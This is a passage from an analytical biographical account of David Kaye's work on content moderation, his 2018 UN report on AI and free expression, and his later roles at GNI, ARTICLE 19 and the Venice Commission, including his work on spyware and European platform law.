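The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who became one of the proposal's main critics, wrote about it for Lawfare soon after it appeared, in *U.N. Special Rapporteur's Latest Report on Online Content Regulation* (2018). In "The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation" (2021), she argued that human rights law leaves so many questions open that a company could use it to defend very different rules, gaining legitimacy from the language of human rights without having to change much. Barrie Sander was more sympathetic to Kaye's approach in a 2020 article in the *Fordham International Law Journal*, but also warned that companies could co-opt it.

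Human rights bodies disagree about laws against Holocaust denial. Kaye explains that the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, considers laws that punish opinions about historical facts incompatible with the treaty. The European Court of Human Rights has been much more willing to let states punish genocide denial. Kaye thought regional law could not excuse a departure from the UN standard, but a platform could still cite some human rights law whether it removed denial or allowed it.

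In the same report, he accepted that applying the UN standards would always raise hard questions, but pointed out that national laws do too. He thought the standards at least gave users, companies and governments a common vocabulary, and that published decisions would make the rules clearer over time.

This is a good reply to the complaint about vagueness, because "community standards" are even vaguer, but it is less convincing on legitimacy. A court can rule against a government, whereas a company that applies a proportionality test to its own rules will tend to find them proportionate. Kaye's proposal therefore needs an outside body with some power over the companies, and without one Douek's worry seems right.

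### The 2018 report on artificial intelligence

Kaye wrote his AI report, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2018), as a companion to his report on content moderation. Amos Toh, his legal adviser, and Carly Nyst contributed what he called essential research and drafting. Presenting it to the General Assembly that October, he said it was time to "demystify" the subject, as UN News reported in *In a 'difficult year' for freedom of expression, AI and digital security* (2018).

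The report describes the systems of 2018. Kaye defined AI as a "constellation" of technologies that help or replace people in particular decision-making and problem-solving tasks. He disliked the term because it suggests that machines work by the same concepts and rules as human intelligence, and he didn't believe they do. He called artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or surpasses people across many fields, "still-distant", and discussed only narrow AI, such as search engines, translation tools and news feeds. The report mentions customer service chatbots but not systems that write essays or computer programs.

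He thought three features of AI deserved attention from human rights lawyers: automation, the analysis of huge datasets, and the ability of machine-learning systems to adapt in ways their designers did not foresee. Automation can reduce prejudice, for example when a border system selects travelers by criminal record or visa status rather than by their faces or religion. But the records may reflect biased policing, and officials who trust the system too much may not check for bias.

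Platforms use software to rank posts and search results for each person, largely by predicting what will interest them. Kaye accepted that people need help finding things online, but he worried that posts with little engagement become hard to find, so an independent news site can lose its audience without anyone having decided to censor it, and users do not know what they have missed. He also suggested that such ranking may encourage inflammatory content and disinformation. He cited a newspaper opinion article and a book, which is thin support for a claim about how platforms affect people.

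**Automated removal.** Instagram's comment filter, DeepText, treated "Mexican" as a slur because the word was associated with "illegal" in its training data. Kaye expected many such mistakes because companies lose little by removing too much. He thought human reviewers would miss some of them because people tend to defer to automated decisions. He also wrote that algorithms could not detect irony or judge cultural context. Language models have since become far better at both, which weakens his argument that automated removal is prone to error. But however accurate the software is, someone whose post disappears still needs to know why and be able to challenge the decision.

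Companies use personal data to profile people, predicting what they will buy or how they will vote and inferring things they never disclosed, such as their health or sexual orientation. Advertisers have used targeting tools to keep job and housing advertisements from older people, women and ethnic minorities. Political campaigns can show different messages to different voters, which makes it harder for voters to argue about the same things.

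As in 2015, Kaye treated freedom of opinion separately from freedom of expression, because the protection of opinion is absolute. The right to hold an opinion includes the right to form one. Threats and forced indoctrination plainly violate it, but the Human Rights Committee has also objected to subtler pressure. In 2003, it ruled against South Korea because the authorities had offered a prisoner better treatment if he gave up his political beliefs.

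Kaye did not say that search engines or news feeds violated the right to hold opinions in this sense, and admitted that he had more questions than answers. Newspaper editors have always chosen what goes on the front page, and advertisers have always tried to persuade, but he thought that AI might differ because of its scale, its personalization and the dominance of a few companies. Users can hardly avoid the leading search engine and may take its results for an objective selection. Still, his caution was wise, because if ordinary ranking counted as interference with an absolute right, no search engine could lawfully operate. He asked for research, and for disclosure of how companies choose what to show.

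Kaye's recommendations to states were mostly about procedure. He said public bodies should consult the public and assess the effects on human rights before buying or using an AI system, and that outside experts should then audit the system regularly. He also said states should apply data protection law to AI and prevent a few companies from controlling the field. He was wary of a single comprehensive AI law, which no state had then proposed, and preferred rules for particular uses. The European Union adopted a comprehensive law, the AI Act, in 2024.

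Kaye was more critical of the fashion for AI ethics, suggesting that companies liked ethical codes partly because they didn't want regulation based on human rights. He thought the codes were useful as a supplement to human rights, which states have legally bound themselves to respect. It annoyed him that a British parliamentary committee had written about 200 pages on AI without mentioning human rights.

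His demands on companies were more specific:

- tell users when AI ranks or removes content, or uses their data
- publish figures on removals, and on how often users challenge them and win
- look for discrimination in both the training data and the results
- assess the effects on human rights before launching a system or taking it into a new country
- open all AI code to audit
- have people, not software, review users' complaints

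Companies object that audits would expose trade secrets. Kaye replied that an independent expert could examine the code in confidence, and that Australia and New Zealand already require the makers of gambling machines to submit their algorithms to regulators. He had less to say about the cost of human review. The largest platforms told him it was becoming infeasible at their scale, but he still asked that a human review every user's complaint. He may have been right to, though he did not estimate how many reviewers this would take.

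### What companies and lawmakers took up

Some of Kaye's ideas have since become common practice, but it is often unclear how much he contributed to this. In September 2019 Facebook announced that it would "look to international human rights standards" in some of its decisions about content. Kaye had proposed something similar more than a year earlier, but many campaigners had also been asking for the change. He recorded it in a footnote to his hate speech report without claiming credit.

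Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, resembles Kaye's social media council. It hears appeals from users and publishes reasoned decisions, but it covers only Meta, while Kaye wanted a body for the whole industry. Kaye's 2018 report can't have given Mark Zuckerberg the idea, because Zuckerberg had suggested a kind of "Supreme Court" for Facebook in an interview with Vox on 2 April 2018, four days before the date on the report. Kaye's influence on the Board's reasoning is much better documented. The Board applies the three-part test to Meta's decisions, and several of its rulings cite his 2018 and 2019 reports.

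In *Hate speech online* (2019), the digital rights network EDRi urged the European Commission to use Kaye's recommendations in drafting the Digital Services Act. The act, which the EU adopted in 2022, requires platforms to give reasons for removals and offer a way to appeal, and requires the largest ones to undergo independent audits. Kaye had asked for all of these measures, as had many others. EDRi's appeal suggests that campaigners found his work useful, but it is not evidence that the Commission followed it.

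Irene Khan, a Bangladeshi lawyer and former head of Amnesty International, succeeded Kaye in August 2020. In her first report to the Human Rights Council, in 2021, she addressed disinformation and, like Kaye, asked companies to follow the Guiding Principles. Some continuity is to be expected, since every rapporteur works from Article 19. Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez, who took over in August 2026, previously ran the Mexico and Central America office of ARTICLE 19, the group that proposed social media councils.

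## What has Kaye done since leaving the UN post in 2020?

After his UN term ended in July 2020, Kaye kept his professorship and clinic at UC Irvine and took part-time posts with organizations that advise on free expression or set standards for it. Only his seat on the Venice Commission depended on a government, that of the United States, which decided in January 2026 to leave the commission.

### The Global Network Initiative

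Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Three years earlier, a Chinese court had jailed the journalist Shi Tao, partly on information Yahoo had supplied about his e-mail account. GNI says that when a government demands user data, the removal of content or a restriction on communications, a company should ask for the demand in writing, interpret it narrowly and consider challenging it if it looks unlawful (Global Network Initiative, 2019).

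Every few years, each company chooses an outside assessor from a GNI-approved list to check whether it does this. The assessor reads the company's internal policies, interviews staff and examines a sample of real cases, such as a police request for someone's messages. GNI's board then reads the confidential report and decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and improving over time. The public gets a summary.

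This has two obvious problems. First, each group of members picks its own representatives on the board, so the companies help to judge one another. The board members who welcomed Kaye's appointment as independent chair included employees of Google, Microsoft, Vodafone and Orange (Global Network Initiative, 2020). Second, the standard is lenient, since a company can meet it by making a good-faith effort even if it hands over a dissident's e-mails. Amnesty International took part in the original negotiations but declined to endorse the principles because it thought they were too weak.

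Secrecy also weakens the Global Network Initiative's (GNI) assessments, because assessors cannot review cases that companies are barred from mentioning. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a founding member, left in October 2013 after the Snowden disclosures because American law prevented the companies from telling other members what they were doing for the National Security Agency. In GNI's defense, its assessors see internal files that no outside campaigner would get, and companies would probably not open them to a body with the power to punish.

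Kaye became chair in October 2020. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes David Kaye as New Member* (2024), during his term the organization expanded its membership, reviewed its strategy and completed its fourth round of assessments, the largest up to then. The account is friendly and slightly careless. It places the start of the pandemic a few months into his term, although the pandemic was under way before he started. It credits him with leadership in general terms but does not identify any rule he changed, so it is hard to tell how much he did about the weaknesses in the assessments.

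GNI is also inconsistent about when he left. He had planned to step down in early 2024, and Global Network Initiative's *GNI welcomes Vicky Bowman as Independent Board Chair* (2024) gives 24 June as his successor's start date. The later announcement lists him as chair until August. He rejoined as an ordinary academic member that October. Some biographies, including Tech Policy Press's, still list him as chair.

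### ARTICLE 19 and two advisory panels

In October 2020 Kaye also became a trustee of ARTICLE 19, the free-expression group whose idea for social media councils he had taken up as rapporteur. In January 2023 his clinic and ARTICLE 19 filed a joint brief with the US Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had helped the group by recommending its videos. Google relied on Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

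The brief asked the court to keep the existing protection, UCI Law reported. Kaye had worried in his 2018 AI report about how platforms rank and recommend posts, but a company that can be sued over a recommendation has a strong reason to hide anything risky, including reporting on terrorism. The court sent the case back in May 2023 without deciding what Section 230 covers.

Kaye has also served on the independent advisory committee of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up in 2017. Its members share a database of "hashes", digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. If one company adds the fingerprint of a video, the others can find copies on their own services and decide whether to remove them. Human rights groups object that outsiders cannot check what is in the database, so if one company wrongly adds a Syrian activist's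 war footage, for example, the mistake may spread to several platforms. The committee can advise the companies on this but cannot overrule them.

In 2025 he joined the High Level Panel of Legal Experts on Media Freedom. It advises the Media Freedom Coalition, a group of about 50 governments that have promised to defend journalists at home and abroad. The panel comments on draft laws and has proposed measures such as emergency visas for journalists in danger. Its members are independent of the governments, and its advice is not binding.

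### The Venice Commission and spyware

On 9 February 2024, UC Irvine announced Kaye's appointment as the American expert on the Venice Commission, which gives governments legal opinions on constitutions, courts, elections and human rights. Rebecca Ingber of Cardozo School of Law became his substitute. The Council of Europe created the commission in 1990, mainly to help the new democracies of Eastern Europe, and it now has 61 member states, including 15 from outside the Council. The United States became a full member in 2013.

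The State Department appointed Kaye for four years, but he does not represent it. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution Res(2002)3 adopting the revised Statute* (2002), members serve in their individual capacity and may not accept instructions. A government can replace its member mid-term only if he resigns or the Commission finds that he is no longer able or qualified to serve.

Kaye's main known contribution is to a report on spyware that he wrote with other members and the Commission adopted in December 2024. In 2019 he had called for a moratorium on spyware sales until governments put safeguards in place. The 2024 report sets out what those safeguards should be, without proposing a permanent ban. A state that uses spyware should have a precise law on who may be targeted, for what reasons and for how long, and should use it only for serious crimes or threats to national security that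 less intrusive methods cannot deal with. A judge or another independent authority should approve each use in advance. An independent body should review it afterwards, and the targets should normally be told so that they can complain.

Most of these conditions come from European case law on wiretapping. They are harder to apply to spyware, because a wiretap records calls, while a program like Pegasus can copy everything on a phone and switch on its microphone. A judge who approves its use for one conversation may in effect approve access to years of messages with people nobody suspects. Advance approval also helps little if the same government chooses the judges and investigates abuses. The whole Commission adopted the text, so not every line is necessarily Kaye's own view.

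Spyware has been one of Kaye's main subjects since he left the UN. In October 2022 he testified to the European Parliament's inquiry committee on Pegasus about spyware's effects on fundamental rights. The committee's investigation included the use of such tools by governments in Poland, Hungary, Greece and Spain. Kaye was unimpressed by self-regulation. When NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus, published a transparency report, he told WIRED that it was not one "in any meaningful way". After Apple warned Indian journalists and opposition politicians that state-sponsored hackers might be targeting their phones, he said it was up to the Indian government to disprove the allegations. That is a high demand, but the government has records that its critics lack.

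### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw the United States from 66 international organizations "as soon as possible". The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the Venice Commission and the body that took over the remaining work of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which Kaye had dealt with as an embassy lawyer in The Hague. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, described the organizations collectively as wasteful, badly run, captured by hostile interests or a threat to American sovereignty, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026), but did not say which of these applied to the Commission.

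The practical loss to the United States is probably small. European Pravda's *US leaves Venice Commission and two international tribunals in The Hague* (2026) points out that the Commission's opinions carry little weight in American politics. They matter much more in a country like Ukraine, which the EU often requires to follow them. Washington has given up a minor way of influencing those opinions. OC Media reported that Georgia's ruling party, whose "foreign agents" law the Commission criticized in 2024, welcomed the American exit.

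Kaye continued his work for the Commission, and on 19 and 20 January, less than two weeks after the order, he was in Vilnius as a rapporteur for its mission to Lithuania. The order was addressed to federal agencies, and he does not work for one. Under the statute, the Commission pays for missions like this, while a member's own government pays for his other travel. So the administration could make it harder for him to attend ordinary meetings but could not stop the Commission from sending him to Vilnius.

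It is less clear when the withdrawal takes effect, because the presidential order gives no date. The Venice Commission's president, Marta Cartabia, regretted the American decision "to initiate the procedure to withdraw" in a statement of 9 January, included in the Commission's *Public Statements*. Her wording suggests more steps were needed. She also said the Commission was open to working with the United States again, as Leblanc reported in *Marta Cartabia regrets withdrawal of United States*. The Council of Europe's *Model Letter of Withdrawal from a Partial Agreement* shows that a government leaves by writing to the Council's Secretary General and stating the date of effect.

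In late September 2026 the United States gave notice that it was leaving GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body. *The Death of International Oversight* (The Intellectualist, 2026) gives 31 December as the last day of US membership and treats the US exit from the Venice Commission as already complete. But on 2 December the Venice Commission still listed Kaye as the US member and Ingber as his substitute, and called the withdrawal "announced".

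Kaye probably still held the seat in early December 2026, though web pages can be out of date. His term would otherwise run until early 2028, but the statute gives each member state one member, so his seat should end when American membership does. That could happen at the end of 2026, as with GRECO, but this is a guess.

### European platform law before Congress

Kaye's views on European regulation have been more mixed than his best-known statement suggests. As rapporteur, he objected to Germany's Network Enforcement Act. In a 2024 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, "The Risks of Internet Regulation", he discussed how well-intentioned rules could endanger free speech. He also warned that governments drifting towards autocracy can justify their own restrictions by pointing to similar ones in democracies.

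On 3 September 2025 he defended the European rules before the House Judiciary Committee. The setting was more hostile than when he testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a year earlier. In July, the Republican majority had published a report calling the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) a "global censorship regime", according to Agence Europe's *US House of Representatives investigates “European threat” to freedom of expression*.

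The committee's chair, Jim Jordan, opened the hearing with a letter that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to Elon Musk on 12 August 2024. The letter appears in the hearing record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation* (2025). It concerned an interview with Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, that Musk was about to broadcast on X. Breton mentioned recent unrest in Britain, which is not in the EU, and said he would "not hesitate to make full use of our toolbox" if X broke the law. Jordan called this a threat against an American company over an American election.

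The other three witnesses were closer to Jordan's side. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, attacked British restrictions on speech. Lorcán Price of Alliance Defending Freedom International, a conservative Christian legal group, opposed the DSA. In *Can't Run; Can't Hide*, his testimony for a second hearing, Price (2026) recalled the warning from the first hearing that the EU would use the act to punish American companies and build a system of "worldwide narrative control". Morgan Reed spoke for an association of app developers. Its biggest funder is Apple, according to a 2022 article that a Democratic member put into the record.

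Kaye (2025), in *Written Testimony of David Kaye*, replied that the DSA did not create new categories of illegal speech. Other laws, mostly those of the member states, still determine what is illegal. The act gives users the right to an explanation and an appeal. It also makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks that their services create, such as the spread of child abuse material or interference in elections. He asked the committee why a "handful of billionaires from the Bay Area" should have so much control over speech, and what its members would do about harmful content instead.

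He was right about the law's basic design but made it sound more harmless than it is. The duty to reduce risks covers some legal speech, and Kaye himself called some of these risks difficult to define. A platform that fails in this duty can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, so it has a reason to remove or bury doubtful posts, which is what Kaye had complained about in Germany. The law also lets the European Commission require large platforms to act in a crisis such as a war or a pandemic, though the platforms choose the measures.

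Breton's letter shows how an official can use vague duties to pressure a company, but it is weaker evidence of how the EU enforces the act. The European Commission said its president had not approved the letter's wording or timing, the interview went ahead, and Breton left office the following month. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading "verified" badges, poor advertising records and obstructing researchers. None of that required X to delete a post. Opponents can still say the EU chose an American company first.

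Kaye was more critical of Britain's Online Safety Act. He said he was concerned about its age checks and its effect on young people's access to information, but that it could hardly be called censorship because people could challenge it in court. This argument is weak because a law can be open to challenge and still censor people, and British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament for violating human rights. They can only declare it incompatible with those rights and leave Parliament to decide what to do. A better reply to Farage would have been that several of the British arrests the committee's members had in mind were made under laws older than the Online Safety Act.

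Kaye used much of his time to argue that the real threat to American speech was at home. He listed, among other things:

- the jailing of at least one foreign student over an opinion article in a campus newspaper
- the exclusion of news organizations from the White House press pool
- the president's lawsuits against broadcasters, and pressure on them from their regulator
- the removal of health and climate information from government websites
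- the use of research funding to control what universities do

These cases differ widely in seriousness. Jailing someone for an article is about as clear a violation of Article 19 as there is. Kaye also included the firing of the official in charge of employment statistics, which he treated as an attack on the public's right to information. That is arguable, but presidents can lawfully dismiss many officials, and the harm to free expression is indirect. He overstated at least one case. He said the Federal Trade Commission had delayed an advertising merger until the firms agreed to run ads on X. The settlement barred them from steering ads away from publishers because of their politics, which may well have helped Musk but did not require anyone to advertise on X.

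His argument was also convenient for the Democrats, who used almost the same one. In the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin’s Opening Statement* (2025), Jamie Raskin, their senior member on the committee, called the hearing a distraction from Trump's "all-out assault on free speech". This doesn't make Kaye wrong, but whether European restrictions are justified doesn't depend on American ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Clear-Eyed Look at the EU’s Digital Rules* (2025) dismissed the hearing as political theater that did little to explain the European laws. Kaye did not soften his position afterwards, and in a podcast that November, Daily Journal's *In the Counsel's Chair* (2025), he discussed why he thought American critics of these laws often argue in bad faith.

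### Koran burnings and climate disinformation

Kaye spent the 2023–2024 academic year at Lund University in Sweden, soon after public Koran burnings in Sweden and Denmark caused a diplomatic crisis with Muslim countries. In December 2023 Denmark made it a crime to treat a religious text "improperly" in public, punishable by up to two years in prison. Sweden did not pass such a law. In his essay "Freedom of Expression's Crisis of Interpretation", published in the *Journal of Democracy* in October 2024, Kaye criticizes the Danish ban as misguided and as a missed chance to protect both minorities and free speech.

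This fits his work at the UN. Human rights law protects people, not religions or books, and the Human Rights Committee considers most blasphemy laws incompatible with the ICCPR. But someone can burn a Koran to incite hatred of Muslims. The Rabat factors, which Kaye had recommended for judging hate speech, would distinguish a man who burns his own copy outside parliament from one who does it outside a mosque while urging a crowd to attack the worshippers. The Danish government could answer that it was also trying to prevent terrorist attacks, and that police can apply a simple ban more easily than a six-part test. But banning speech because other people threaten violence over it rewards the threats.

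In 2026 he wrote a research paper, "Climate Disinformation, the Digital Services Act and Freedom of Expression", and spoke on the subject at a conference in Amsterdam that February. The subject is awkward for a defender of the DSA because false statements about the climate are usually legal. The act's rules on illegal content therefore don't cover them, and regulators would have to rely on the vaguer duty to reduce risks. A platform could respond without deleting anything, for example by not paying people for such posts or by showing who paid for an advertisement. Regulators who pushed for more would come closer to doing what Jordan accused them of.

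### AI governance after 2020

Since leaving the UN, Kaye has published much less on AI than on spyware or platform law. In December 2023, the development news site Devex published his essay "The race to lead on AI risks sidelining human rights". Governments were then competing to host AI summits and write AI principles. Britain had just held its summit at Bletchley Park, and the EU was finishing its AI Act. Kaye's concern was much the same as in 2018, when he complained that ethical codes were replacing human rights law.

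A few weeks later, in Tech Policy Press, he assessed the interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed the body's 39 members, drawn from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, in October 2023 to propose how the world should govern the technology. The interim report named human rights law as one of the foundations of AI governance but left open which institution would apply it. That question is important for someone with Kaye's approach, because a principle that no one enforces constrains companies little more than the voluntary codes did.

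His more recent academic work has mostly covered speech, democracy and international law in general. His UC Irvine page lists a Tech Policy Press item on AI and racism at the border among his media appearances, but no academic article since 2020 with AI as its main subject. In May 2026 he was one of the foreign experts in Taipei reviewing how well Taiwan follows the ICCPR. Taiwan is not a UN member and cannot report to the Human Rights Committee, so it wrote the treaty into its own law and invites outsiders to review its compliance instead.
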